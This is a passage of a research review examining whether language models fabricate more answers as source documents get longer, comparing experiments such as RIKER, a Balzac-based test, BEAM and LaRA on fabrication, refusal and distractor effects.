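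Some of this could be noise. The long group has only 108 questions, so chance could produce both o1-preview's 5-point recovery and Qwen's 8-point recovery. The 12-point gap between the experts' results on short and medium documents is harder to dismiss. The list of tasks suggests that the gap arises because the short group contains many academic papers, which people find hard. One task has 50 questions that each draw on several academic papers or textbooks. Its typical source has 27,000 words, and the experts got only 22% right. Another has 19 questions about past conversations between a user and an assistant, with a typical length of 77,000 words, and the experts got 89% right.

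Bai and colleagues explain the models' results the same way, saying that the mix of tasks differs too much between length groups. They advise comparing different models within one length group, not one model across groups. This advice is sound and would apply equally well to TRIVIA+. *Randomized YaRN Improves Length Generalization for Long-Context Reasoning* (2026) traces the problem to the benchmark's use of real documents, which makes it impossible to set length and difficulty independently.

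Two further details make the results for the long group hard to interpret. First, the ten open models, including Qwen, had windows of 128,000 tokens, which is less than 100,000 words. Every document in the long group was over 128,000 words, so Bai and colleagues cut out the middle to make it fit, and these models read considerably less than the full document. Second, the same cut affected which questions entered the benchmark. Three models with similar windows screened each question, and Bai and colleagues sent it back as too easy if all three got it right. An easy question about the missing middle of a very long document could therefore pass this screen when an equally easy question about a short document would not.

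### Do longer sources usually come with easier questions?

*Beyond Context Length* (2026) found that three measures of question difficulty did not increase with the length of the source, even though a longer document gives a question-writer more material to combine. It examined 6,550 long-context questions from 17 tasks and measured how much evidence each question requires, how widely that evidence is scattered, and how deep the reasoning goes. The correlation with length was −0.24 for the amount of evidence, −0.18 for its scatter and −0.01 for depth, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one.

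These correlations are weak. When the researchers subtracted each task's average, so that they compared questions only with others from the same task, the correlation between length and scatter shrank from −0.18 to −0.02. Nearly all of it had come from which tasks had long sources. The correlation between length and the amount of evidence shrank less, to −0.16, so even within a task, questions about longer sources tended to need slightly less of the text.

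A benchmark that pools its questions and sorts them by length can therefore make long sources look easier than they are. *100-LongBench* (2025), which controlled the length of its texts, found that scores generally fell as the text grew.

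## Do models fabricate more when only the length of the source changes?

Most models fabricate more as the source gets longer, but the size of the increase varies widely. In the largest experiment, two models each invented answers to 7% of probe questions when the source was 32,000 tokens long. At 200,000 tokens, one invented answers to 10% and the other to 70%. A newer test of different models recorded no fabrications at any length, but the models declined to answer more of the answerable questions as the source got longer.

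These experiments avoid the main problem with TRIVIA+ because the researchers set the length and ask the same kinds of question at every length. But none of the experiments changes only the length, and the other changes affect how far we can trust each result.

### How RIKER produces sources of different lengths

RIKER uses a program to turn a database of invented facts into leases, sales agents' field reports and staff evaluations, and it can produce as much text as a researcher wants. The program draws names from shared lists, so the agent who closed a lease can also appear in a field report and a staff evaluation. It varies the wording and the order of sections so that the documents don't all look alike.

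Some probe questions ask about a person or company that appears in none of the documents. The program picks an unused name from the same list, so the name is plausible. Others ask for a detail that one document lacks, such as the pet deposit in a lease with no clause about pets. The right answers are "Unknown" and "N/A". Each question also specifies a format for the model's final answer so that a program can check it.

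Roig's second study, from March 2026, tested 35 open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, on such questions. The sources had 32,000, 128,000 or 200,000 tokens. Each model ran eight times at each of four temperatures (temperature controls how randomly a model picks the next token). The experiment used 172 billion tokens in total.

Roig works for Kamiwaza AI, which sells AI software to businesses and so has a commercial interest in the subject. None of the 35 models is Kamiwaza's own. Another company, Signal65, provided computers for the tests.

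### Fabrication rates at three lengths

These are some of the results. Each figure is the lowest fabrication rate that the model reached at any temperature:

| Model | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 4.5 | 1.19% | 3.19% | not tested |
| MiniMax M2 | 6.55% | 7.22% | not tested |
| Qwen3 Next 80B | 7.04% | 7.99% | 10.25% |
| GLM 4.6 | 7.04% | 13.75% | 69.53% |
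| GLM 4.7 | 16.27% | 10.42% | 46.73% |
| Qwen3 235B | 19.84% | 22.08% | 33.15% |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.30% | 29.79% | 26.02% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.98% | 32.15% | not tested |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 41.67% | 53.89% | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 47.35% | 28.33% | not tested |

Of the 26 models that ran at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, 19 had a higher fabrication rate at the longer length and seven had a lower one. The median change was a rise of just under four points.

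Roig names three of the seven models whose fabrication rate fell (Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.2 1B and IBM's Granite 4.0 H Small) and notes that all three did badly on the test overall. But GLM 4.7's rate also fell, by six points between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and its overall accuracy at 128,000 tokens was 83%, the seventh best of the 26 models. So a fourfold increase in length doesn't always raise the fabrication rate, even in a capable model.

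All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens fabricated more often there than at 32,000, although for Qwen3 4B the difference was less than a percentage point. GLM 4.6 did far worse than the others because it did badly at nearly everything. Its overall accuracy dropped from 93% at 32,000 tokens to 38% at 200,000, a length it nominally supports. Even the small Llama 3.2 3B was more accurate than that at 32,000.

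Only 0.14% of GLM 4.6's replies at the highest temperature ran on until they hit the length limit, so repetition loops, which sometimes occur with very long sources, probably don't explain the collapse. In Roig's first study, which used other questions, GLM 4.6's fabrication rate also rose from 10% to 23% to 79% over the same three lengths. The collapse is therefore unlikely to be an accident of one set of questions, though both results come from the same author and method.

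### Only 11 models ran at 200,000 tokens

The study's best-known claim is that no model kept its fabrication rate below 10% at 200,000 tokens. This is true of the models tested at that length, but it depends heavily on which models were included. At 128,000 tokens, five models were below 10%: GLM 4.5, MiniMax M2, DeepSeek V3.1, Qwen3 Next and MiniMax M2.1. Four of these were not tested at 200,000 tokens because Roig left out models that did not natively support the longest sources. The fifth, Qwen3 Next, exceeded 10% by a quarter of a percentage point. The other ten models were already above 10% at 128,000 tokens.

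This study therefore doesn't show whether GLM 4.5 or DeepSeek V3.1 would have stayed under 10%. That may be impossible to test, since those models weren't built to read that much text, but the question matters for newer models with longer context windows.

GLM 4.5 had the lowest fabrication rate of any model at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and its rate rose from 1.19% to 3.19%. The headline that fabrication nearly triples refers to this increase of two percentage points, which is large as a ratio only because the starting rate was so low.

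We can remove the effect of the changing panel by following the same 11 models through all three lengths. These averages are calculated from Roig's published rates:

| Average fabrication rate | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 11 models | 23.6% | 26.6% | 39.1% |
| Without GLM 4.6 and GLM 4.7 | 26.3% | 29.8% | 34.8% |

The average fabrication rate rises by three points up to 128,000 tokens and by more than 12 after that. Two thirds of the later rise comes from the two GLM models. The other nine models still show an increase of five points, but two of them are the same Qwen model stored at different numerical precision, so the nine are closer to eight independent models.

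### Longer sources also contained different documents

RIKER doesn't lengthen a source by adding text to it. The program generates a new and larger collection of documents, with new questions. In Roig's first study, the collections compare as follows:

| | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens | 200,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Documents | 110 | 369 | 637 |
| Leases | 9% | 10% | 9% |
| Field reports | 40% | 59% | 60% |
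| Staff evaluations | 51% | 31% | 31% |

The mix of documents changed along with the length between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens but hardly changed between 128,000 and 200,000, so the second comparison better isolates the effect of length.

The first study includes ordinary questions, whose answers are in a single document. Of the 24 models tested on these questions at both 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, ten got more right at 128,000. All 11 models tested at 200,000 tokens got fewer right than they did at 128,000. Qwen3 235B, for example, scored 85% at 32,000 tokens, 92% at 128,000 and 84% at 200,000. The improvement between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens probably has more to do with the questions and documents than with any benefit of reading four times as much text.

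Most hallucinations in TRIVIA+ are wrong answers to questions that the source does answer, so RIKER's ordinary questions are a closer match for them than its probe questions. The match isn't exact, because some failures on ordinary questions may be incorrect refusals.

Changing the questions alone can change the fabrication rate. Roig gave ten models four different sets of questions about one 128,000-token collection, and the rate varied between sets by less than one percentage point for the steadiest model and by seven points for the least steady. Different questions could therefore easily explain Qwen3 Next's one-point rise between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, but not GLM 4.6's 56-point rise between 128,000 and 200,000.

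Longer sources in RIKER also contain more similar documents. A collection of 60 leases has many more deposits that a model could mistake for the missing one than a collection of ten. RIKER therefore measures the effect of adding more documents of the same kind. Padding a source with irrelevant text might have a different effect.

### Invented facts in Balzac's novels

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) inserted invented facts into Honoré de Balzac's *La Comédie humaine*, a cycle of novels about two million tokens long, and asked models 30 questions about the altered text. Because the facts were invented, even a model trained on Balzac can't answer from memory.

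The quiz tests whether a model can find facts stated in the text, draw conclusions that follow from them, and recognise when the text doesn't contain the answer. The "faithfulness" score is the share of correct responses to questions the text doesn't answer, and subtracting it from 100% gives something close to a fabrication rate. Judging by the scores, each skill seems to have ten questions.

Ebrahimzadeh and Salili tested four models from commercial providers. Each model read sources at ten lengths, from 10% to 100% of the most it could take in, with the facts at ten different positions. That makes 100 quizzes per model, and a second round with a stricter prompt made it 200. These are the faithfulness scores with the standard prompt:

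| Model | Longest source | Average over all lengths | At the longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 1,000,000 tokens | 86.5% | 86.0% |
| ChatGPT-5-mini | 272,000 tokens | 74.1% | 73.0% |
| Claude-4.5-haiku | 175,000 tokens | 83.2% | 78.0% |
| Deepseek-v3.2-chat | 128,000 tokens | 86.7% | 84.0% |

The table slightly understates the differences because its averages include the longest sources. Claude's average over the nine shorter lengths is 83.8%, so its drop at the longest length is 5.8 points. The drop is 3.0 points for Deepseek, 1.2 for ChatGPT and 0.6 for Gemini.

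All four models did a little worse with the longest sources, but the evidence for a real decline is weak. If each quiz has ten questions about missing information, each score in the last column is based on 100 answers. Even if we treat those answers as independent, the margin of error would be seven to nine points, which is larger than Claude's drop.

Setting the lengths as percentages also means that "short" differs between models. Gemini's shortest source had 100,000 tokens, more than three times as many as the shortest in RIKER. Its faithfulness score stayed steady from 100,000 to a million tokens, but we can't tell from this whether it would have been higher at 10,000.

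Ebrahimzadeh and Salili made the shorter sources by summarising the novels, so the sources differed in style as well as length. The longer ones are closer to Balzac's own text.

Length had a clearer effect on questions that the text answers. Claude found 79% of the stated facts on average but 68% at its longest length, while ChatGPT's rate fell from 96% on average to 89% at its longest. Gemini and Deepseek stayed at 98% or above. Position also mattered, as ChatGPT found only about 80% of the facts when they were exactly halfway through the source, and Claude drew barely half of the right conclusions when the facts were near the middle.

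### Telling the model not to make things up

The standard prompt asked for the most logical answer that follows from the text and did not mention that the text might contain no answer. The stricter prompt also told the model to reply "Not mentioned in the text or story" if the text contained no answer, and ended with "Don't make it up."

Averaged over all lengths, this instruction raised ChatGPT-5-mini's faithfulness from 74% to 90% and Deepseek's from 87% to 91%. It changed Gemini's and Claude's by less than one percentage point.

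For ChatGPT, the improvement came at a high price, because the model also began to reject questions whose answers were in the text. These are its scores at 272,000 tokens:

| ChatGPT-5-mini at its longest length | Standard prompt | "Don't make it up" |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information recognised | 73% | 90% |
| Stated facts found | 89% | 72% |
| Correct conclusions drawn | 88% | 68% |

The instruction prevented 17 fabricated answers per hundred unanswerable questions, but it also eliminated 17 correct answers per hundred questions about facts stated in the source. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili call this loss a "safety tax". The loss grew with length, since it averaged only six points across all lengths.

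Whether the instruction is worth using depends on how often users ask about things that aren't in the document. If nine questions in ten have an answer in the document, the instruction makes this model give about 15 fewer correct answers per hundred questions and prevents fewer than two fabricated answers.

In another test, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili filled each model's context window and scattered ten facts through it in nine statistical patterns. When the facts clustered tightly around the middle, ChatGPT found none of them and drew no correct conclusions, but it scored 100% for faithfulness with either prompt, apparently just because it refused to answer.

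They take this as strong evidence that ChatGPT has trouble with clustered facts. With the standard prompt, it had found all ten facts when they were mostly near the two ends of the text, and the calculated odds of this contrast arising by chance are about one in 100,000. But the calculation treats the ten answers as independent, while the model gives all 30 answers in a single reply, so it can lose every point by wrongly concluding once that the facts aren't there. There was also only one quiz per pattern and prompt, so the result is much less certain than the odds suggest.

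### The same questions in a growing text

Eliav (2026), in *Prompt Design at Scale*, came closest to changing length alone. A program wrote entries for 8,780 invented star systems, guilds and creatures, and Eliav cut the text at six lengths, from about 2,000 to about 512,000 tokens, so each longer text contains all the shorter ones. Eliav asked the same twenty questions about the shortest text at every length, along with new questions for each length. Because the added text always comes after the shortest text, the twenty repeated questions only test facts near the beginning.

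The models are also newer. Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash were tested at all six lengths, while Claude Haiku 4.5 and two Qwen models were tested only up to 128,000 tokens. Each text came in four formats, including tables and plain prose.

Eliav found no fabrications in 5,760 answers to one set of questions, which asked for details that the text never gives about an entity. The answers cover at most 120 different questions, repeated across models, formats and runs, so the sample is less varied than it looks. Even so, the result differs strikingly from RIKER's.

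Another set contained a false statement. The text might say that a star is 412,000 kilometres wide, and the question would give the width as 500,000 and ask whether that is right. The models almost never agreed with the false figure, doing so only 19 times in the whole experiment. But as the text grew, they increasingly declined to answer:

| Refusals on false-statement questions | 2,000 tokens | 16,000 | 64,000 | 128,000 | 256,000 | 512,000 |
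|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 14% | 70% | 90% | – | – |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 15% | 6% | 32% | 22% | 58% | 79% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 35% | 25% |
| Qwen 27B | 1% | 0% | 13% | 36% | – | – |
| Qwen 35B | 4% | 10% | 9% | 15% | – | – |

The text contains the correct figure in every case, so all these refusals are incorrect. Eliav found the same trend in the twenty recurring questions.

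The refusals make the absence of fabrications harder to interpret. Declining to answer a question about a missing detail counts as correct, whatever the reason. By 128,000 tokens, Haiku declined nine out of ten questions that it could have answered, so it would have declined most of the unanswerable ones even without checking whether the detail was there. Eliav acknowledges that the scoring can't separate such refusals from those where the model noticed that the detail was missing.

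The table provides good evidence that length did not increase fabrication for Gemini 3.5 Flash up to 128,000 tokens. Over that range, the model invented nothing and declined at most 4% of the false-statement questions, so it wasn't avoiding fabrication by refusing everything. The table provides very little evidence about the effect of length on Haiku above 16,000 tokens.

A model can have a fabrication rate of zero and still hallucinate. Eliav also asked ordinary questions, such as the name of a particular star. The models got at least 98% of these right at lengths up to 64,000 tokens. At 512,000 tokens, in the format with headings and bullet points, Sonnet 5 got 67% right. Three quarters of its errors were refusals, and the rest, about one in twelve of all its answers, contradicted the text. These contradictions count as hallucinations under the definition used for TRIVIA+, and they became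 more common as the text got longer.

### Long conversations

Two more experiments use a benchmark called BEAM, whose sources are simulated conversations between a user and an AI assistant. Tavakoli, Salemi and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond a Million Tokens*, built conversations of four lengths between 100,000 and ten million tokens. Each comes with two questions that the conversation doesn't answer, and a language model judges whether the response says so. Three of the models they tested could read a conversation of a million tokens in full:

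| Score on unanswerable questions | 100,000 tokens | 500,000 tokens | 1,000,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 80% | 71% | 64% |
| GPT-4.1 nano | 48% | 56% | 49% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 20% | 19% | 22% |

Gemini got steadily worse with length, while the other two models showed no trend. With 40 unanswerable questions at the shortest length and about 70 at each other length, even Gemini's 16-point drop is just within the range of chance. The conversations also differ between lengths, and all three models are now old.

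*How Much Conversation History Does an AI Agent Need?* (Kim and Koch, 2026) kept the BEAM questions the same and changed how much of the conversation the model saw. A search program ranked passages by relevance to the question, and the model, Qwen2.5-14B, received the top one, three, five, ten or twenty. Based on total token use, each question took about 2,300 tokens with three passages, 7,300 with ten and 14,200 with twenty. These lengths are much closer to those in TRIVIA+ than any in RIKER are.

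Going from three passages to ten lowered the model's score on unanswerable questions by 11 points and raised its score on answerable ones by seven. We would expect this if the extra text supplied both useful evidence and material for fabricated answers. But going from ten passages to twenty raised the score on unanswerable questions by about two points.

The scores are also doubtful. The judge was given the answer and a marking criterion, but not the question or the conversation. In one case, it gave no marks to "No information available", although that was the response the criterion required. Kim and Koch therefore say that a higher score does not show that the model correctly declined to answer more often.

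### Why the experiments disagree

The three experiments on documents differ in several ways at once:

| | RIKER, second study | Balzac's novels | Invented star systems, guilds and creatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 35 open-weight models | four from commercial providers | three commercial, two open-weight |
| Length in tokens | 32,000–200,000 | from 12,800–128,000 to 100,000–1,000,000, depending on the model | 2,000–512,000 |
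| Unanswerable questions | non-existent people and companies; missing details | things the story never mentions | missing details of entities in the text |
| What else changes with length | documents and questions | shorter texts are summaries | most of the questions |
| Scoring | a program | GPT-5-mini | a program |
| Fabrication in longer sources | usually higher, sometimes far higher | level or slightly higher | none at any length |

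The choice of models probably accounts for much of the gap between RIKER and the Balzac study. They have no model in common, but both tested DeepSeek models at lengths up to 128,000 tokens and found small increases. In RIKER, DeepSeek V3.1's fabrication rate rose from 6.4% at 32,000 tokens to 7.4% at 128,000. In the Balzac study, Deepseek-v3.2-chat failed 13% of the questions about missing information at shorter lengths and 16% at 128,000. The steepest rises in RIKER were in GLM models, which neither of the other two experiments includes.

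The questions and prompts also differ, which may explain why the overall failure rates are so far apart. Balzac's novels have no blank fields to fill in, but the standard prompt encouraged models to infer an answer, and even the best model failed 13% of the time. RIKER's questions specify how to reply, and its best model failed about 1% of the time at 32,000 tokens.

Scoring errors seem less likely to be responsible. GPT-5-mini, the grader in the Balzac study, appears to be one of the four models it graded, which is a reason for caution, but a human grader agreed with it on 59 of the 60 answers checked. Errors that were equally common at every length would also affect the overall rates much more than how those rates change with length.

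None of the experiments shows a general fall in hallucination like the one in TRIVIA+. Rates fell only for particular models, such as GLM 4.7 between 32,000 and 128,000 tokens, and rose for most other models in the same test. But only two studies, Eliav's and Kim and Koch's, tested sources as short as most of those in TRIVIA+. In that range, Eliav found no fabrications and almost no wrong answers, though some models already refused questions they could have answered. Kim and Koch's scores went both down and up.

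## What in a long source could lead a model to invent an answer?

Models seem most likely to invent an answer when a long source contains passages that resemble the answer or related text that doesn't answer the question. They also get less accurate when the source is simply longer or when the evidence is in the middle, but experiments on those two effects rarely show whether the model made something up or failed to find the answer.

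It helps to keep the possible failures apart:

| | The source contains the answer | The source does not contain it |
|---|---|---|
| The model gives some other answer | wrong answer | invented answer |
| The model says the answer isn't there | missed answer | correct response |

Wrong and invented answers are hallucinations, but missed answers are not. Many long-context studies report only accuracy, which doesn't distinguish wrong answers from missed ones. A study can't detect invented answers if every question has an answer in the source.

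### Length itself

To isolate length, researchers take a problem that a model can solve and pad it with text that has nothing to do with it.

Levy, Jacoby and Goldberg (2024), in *Same Task, More Tokens*, wrote true-or-false questions that each depend on two facts. For example, the text says that Julie Baker is younger than Julian Barton and that Samantha Arnold is younger than Julie, and the question is whether Samantha is younger than Julian. When padding lengthened the text from 250 to 3,000 tokens, the average accuracy of five models fell from 92% to 68%. Random guessing scores 50%, so the models lost more than half their advantage over chance.

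Accuracy fell even when the padding was only more copies of the two relevant paragraphs, although it fell less for OpenAI's two models in that test. This padding contained no irrelevant text, so distraction can't explain the drop.

As the text grew, some models more often replied that it did not contain enough information, which is a missed answer. Some also came to favour "False", although half of the correct answers were "True", and a mistaken "False" contradicts the source. The overall accuracy figures don't separate these two kinds of error.

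Those models are out of date, and 3,000 tokens is now a short source. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, used a stricter design and up to 30,000 tokens of padding. They put the facts at the start and the question at the end, and checked separately whether the model could recite the problem word for word. At 30,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, could recite 970 of 1,000 multiple-choice questions, but its accuracy on the questions was 24% lower than without padding.

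Du and colleagues then replaced the padding with blank spaces, and finally masked it, which means they blocked the model from taking any of it into account. The model then had exactly the same words to work with as in the short version, only with a larger distance between the facts and the question. These are the results with masked padding:

| Task | Llama, no padding | Llama, 30,000 tokens | Mistral 7B, no padding | Mistral 7B, 30,000 tokens |
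|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97% | 47% | 66% | 32% |
| School maths problems | 86% | 67% | 65% | 49% |
| Multiple-choice questions | 63% | 42% | 54% | 42% |
| Writing code | 57% | 7% | 35% | 27% |

One likely reason, which Du and colleagues take from earlier work, is that models see some distances between pieces of text much more often than others during training. Mistral did better when it first copied out the relevant facts and then solved the problem from that copy alone. Its score on maths problems with 26,250 tokens of padding rose from 36% to 67%.

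Stronger models coped much better. With 30,000 blank spaces, GPT-4o lost seven points on the maths problems and one on the multiple-choice questions, while Gemini 2.0 gained six on the first and lost four on the second. (The published results for Claude are hard to trust, because the rows for two different tasks are identical.)

The effect still appears in newer models, though. *Reasoning Shift* (2026) tested four of them, including Gemini 3 Flash and Kimi K2 Thinking, on olympiad mathematics problems surrounded by other material. Their performance fell by 9% to 15%. The models also wrote up to 74% fewer reasoning tokens on the same problems, so they may do worse on long inputs partly because they stop reasoning sooner.

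All this predicts more error, but it provides little evidence about whether models invent answers. In the example that Du and colleagues print, the problem states that *x*1 is 100, *x*2 equals *x*1, and *x*3 is *x*2 plus 46. After 25,000 blank spaces, the model correctly worked out that *x*2 is 100. It then wrote that it did not have the value of *x*2 and declined to answer, which is a missed answer rather than a hallucination. Some of the other failures must be wrong answers, which count as hallucinations, but the study does not report how many. Neither padding experiment included questions that the text left unanswered.

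### Passages that resemble the answer

Real documents often contain passages that almost answer a question. Chroma's *Context Rot* (2025) tested how these affect 18 models. In one test, a long text included a sentence saying that the best writing tip the author got from a college classmate was to write every week, and the models were asked for that tip. Chroma then added up to four distractors, including one that gives a college professor's tip to write every day and another that gives the classmate's worst advice.

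A single distractor lowered accuracy, and four lowered it further. Distractors also lowered accuracy more in longer texts, even when their number stayed the same.

When the models failed, some, especially the GPT models, confidently gave an answer based on a distractor, while others, especially Claude models, tended to respond that they could not find the answer. A model that gives "write every day" as the classmate's tip has taken advice that is in the text and attributed it to the wrong person, which contradicts the source. Distractors therefore do predict more hallucination, at least in models that tend to answer rather than decline.

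The size of the effect in ordinary use is less clear. The distractor test used only one hidden sentence for each of two topics. Chroma also has a commercial interest in the result, because it works on search tools for AI applications, which are partly meant to keep irrelevant text away from the model.

*LV-Eval*, an older benchmark by Yuan, Ning and colleagues, provides similar evidence. It uses the same questions with texts of five lengths, from 16,000 to 256,000 words, and some of the texts contain planted confusing facts. If the right answer was Albert Einstein, the text might also mention an Italian astronomer called Albert Beverley and a mathematician called John Einstein. Such facts could substantially lower the scores of the 12 models tested. But the scoring checks for keywords from the right answer, so a model loses marks for declining to answer as well as for giving a wrong answer.

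Text that merely resembles the evidence may do no more harm than unrelated text. Levy and colleagues compared padding taken from other questions of the same type with extracts from unrelated books, expecting the books to be easier to ignore. For most models, the books hurt performance more. However, the similar paragraphs never mentioned the people in the question, so a model had little reason to mistake them for the answer.

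Longer sources usually contain more near misses, passages that seem to answer the question but don't. This could be one reason most models fabricated more in Roig's larger collections of leases and reports.

### Where the evidence sits

*Lost in the Middle* (Liu et al., 2023) reported that models do worse when the evidence is near the middle of a long text than when it is at either end. The title has become the usual name for the effect.

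Levy and colleagues similarly found that, in some of their models, accuracy was often highest when the two relevant paragraphs came last, just before the question. But accuracy fell with length wherever the paragraphs were, so position can't explain the whole effect. Du and colleagues reached the same conclusion by placing the facts immediately before the question, with up to 30,000 blank spaces ahead of them. Accuracy still fell by up to 20% for Llama and 17% for Mistral.

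Results for later models depend on the task. Chroma placed its hidden sentence at 11 positions and saw no notable difference between them. In another Chroma test, models had to copy out a long run of one repeated word that contained a single different word, and they were most likely to put the different word in the right place when it came early. In the Balzac study, two of the four models still had trouble with facts near the middle.

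None of this shows that position leads to invention. ChatGPT-5-mini, for example, refused to answer when the facts were clustered in the middle of the Balzac text. Position also can't matter in the usual way if the question is about a person who appears nowhere in the source, because there is no evidence whose position could vary. It could matter if the question is about a detail that one particular document lacks, since the model still has to find that document to establish that the detail is missing.

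### Text that never settles the question

A source can cover a subject in detail without answering the question. Rashtchian and Juan (2025), in *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation*, give the example of a user who asks which laboratory had the room 404 that supposedly gave the "Page Not Found" error its number. An article that explains what a 404 error is and why it occurs is highly relevant, but it doesn't name the laboratory.

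Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Sufficient Context*, call a source sufficient if it supports a plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it doesn't. They gave five models 115 difficult questions, for which people had judged whether the accompanying text was sufficient:

| Model | Wrong, sufficient text | Wrong, insufficient text | Declined, insufficient text | Correct anyway, insufficient text |
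|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 14% | 40% | 50% | 10% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 15% | 62% | 23% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 37% | 54% | 10% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 17% | 19% | 73% | 8% |
| Gemma 27B | 25% | 35% | 56% | 10% |

All five models gave wrong answers more often when the text was insufficient, but the difference was tiny for GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash. Only 52 questions had insufficient text, so each percentage in the last three columns could be off by up to 14 points.

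"Wrong" here means the answer disagrees with a reference answer. The last column contains answers that were right even though the text did not contain enough information to answer the question, usually because the model knew or guessed them. Most of these are also hallucinations under the TRIVIA+ definition. Counting them all as hallucinations would raise the rate on insufficient text from 40% to 50% for Gemini 1.5 Pro and from 15% to 38% for GPT-4o.

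### Why more text can mean fewer refusals

Joren and colleagues also compared models that received text with the same models answering from memory. With text, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's abstention rate fell from 84% to 52%, and Gemini 1.5 Pro's from 100% to 19%. GPT-4o's fell only slightly, from 34% to 31%.

Part of this is desirable, because the text often contained the answer, but the cases where it didn't are worrying. Rashtchian and Juan report that Gemma, a smaller Google model, gave wrong answers to 10% of questions with no text and to 66% with insufficient text. That comparison probably exaggerates the effect. In the breakdown that Joren and colleagues published, the rate without text covers all the questions in a dataset, while the rate with insufficient text covers only a subset, which may be harder.

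Rashtchian and Juan suggest that models decline less often when given irrelevant or incomplete text because any extra text makes them more confident, but they did not test this. Another possible explanation is that the text supplies candidate answers. A model asked to name a laboratory may have no name to give from memory, but five web pages about the early internet would give it several to choose from. Chroma's results fit this second explanation, since the models' wrong answers often came from the distractors.

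The instructions may also matter. When Joren and colleagues gave the larger models text, the prompt required a response ending in "The answer is:" and did not mention declining, which may have discouraged some refusals.

The prompt is probably not the only reason models decline too rarely. In *FaithEval*, Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues (2025) took about 2,400 questions and passages from ten existing datasets, used GPT-4o to edit the answer out of each passage, and told models to reply "unknown" if the text had no answer. Even the best models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, replied "unknown" to only 62% and 60% of the questions. Microsoft's Phi-3-medium did so for 7%, or 25% if other ways of declining also count.

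These tests show what happens when evidence is missing, but they don't vary the length of the source. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *LaRA*, come closer to doing both. They asked 11 models questions about novels, academic papers and financial reports, and gave each model either the whole document or five excerpts chosen by a search program. The excerpts came to about 3,000 tokens at most. One set of questions asked about things that the document never mentions. These averages, calculated from the published scores, show how often the models correctly said so:

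| Unanswerable questions correctly declined | Excerpts | Whole document |
|---|---|---|
| Documents of about 32,000 tokens | 82% | 71% |
| Documents of about 128,000 tokens | 72% | 50% |

Models invented more answers when they read the whole document than when they read only a few excerpts, and the gap doubled in the longer documents. This is good evidence that related but useless text encourages invention, because the questions were the same in both cases. Models that see only excerpts might also decline more often whatever the question, but that can't explain the whole gap. On simple lookup questions, models did as well with excerpts as with whole documents of 32,000 tokens, and five points better than with those of 128,000.

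The comparison between the two rows is weaker because the longer documents are different texts with different questions. The score fell by about ten points even for the excerpts, whose length hadn't changed, so about half of the 22-point fall for whole documents may have nothing to do with how much the model read.

### Conflict with what the model learned in training

If a document contradicts what a model learned in training, the model may answer from its training instead of the document.

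Ming and colleagues tested whether models follow a passage that contradicts the correct answer, using about a thousand school science questions. For each question, they had GPT-4o write a passage supporting a false answer. In one passage, wood floats because it is magnetic, and the evidence is invented history about Scandinavian shipbuilders. They instructed the model to use only the passage, so the faithful answer is the false one. GPT-4o got 96% of the original questions right without a passage, but chose the answer the passage supported only 47.5% of the time. On a sample of the questions, people chose the supported answer 95% of the time.

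A simple check found the exact wording of the false answer in only 69% of the passages, although most models still had a large gap on that subset. When a model doesn't give the passage's false answer, the accuracy score doesn't show whether it gave the true answer or another false one. Most users would also want a model to reject a false claim, such as that wood is magnetic, unless they need to know what the passage claims.

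This cause would clearly lead to more hallucination as TRIVIA+ defines it, because its annotators judged answers against the article even when the article was wrong. There is much less reason to think the problem gets worse with length, which Ming and colleagues did not vary. It might get worse if models rely on memory more often when they have trouble finding the evidence in a long text. A test that scores answers only against the truth could even count an answer from memory as correct.

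Memory can't explain the results of most experiments on how text length affects fabrication, though. Roig, Eliav, and Ebrahimzadeh and Salili all used invented facts, so their models had nothing relevant to remember. Something else, such as the near misses, must have made some of them fabricate more in longer texts.

A source can also contradict itself, which seems more likely the more documents it contains. In another part of FaithEval, two passages give different answers to the same question, and the model is instructed to reply "conflict" if it detects the disagreement. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did so 94% of the time and GPT-4o 93%, but Phi-3-medium only 4%. If a model gives just one of the two answers, the source both supports and contradicts that answer, and many grading schemes have no good label for such cases.

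### When a longer source helps

Extra text can also prevent hallucinations, because it may contain evidence that a short excerpt lacks. Li and colleagues saw this with questions that compare two parts of a document, such as how a character's appearance changes during a novel. With excerpts, the 11 models answered 46% of these questions correctly for 32,000-token documents and 32% for 128,000-token ones. With the whole document, they answered 62% and 46% correctly. The search program often found only one half of the comparison.

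That result is about accuracy, so some of the failures with excerpts may have been refusals. Joren and colleagues counted wrong answers separately from refusals when they tested a small Mistral model. It answered 60% of HotpotQA questions wrongly from memory and 44% wrongly when given text, while its abstention rate hardly changed. On MuSiQue, a harder dataset, its wrong answers fell only from 64% to 59%, and most of the extra correct answers replaced refusals.

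Whether a longer source helps or harms therefore depends on two opposing effects. Let *s* be the share of questions that the source is sufficient to answer, *a* the rate of wrong answers on those questions, and *b* the rate on the rest. The overall rate is

*s* × *a* + (1 − *s*) × *b*

A longer source tends to raise *s*, which lowers the overall rate if *b* is larger than *a*. But it may also raise *a*, because of distractors and the length itself, and *b*, by giving the model more material for an invented answer.

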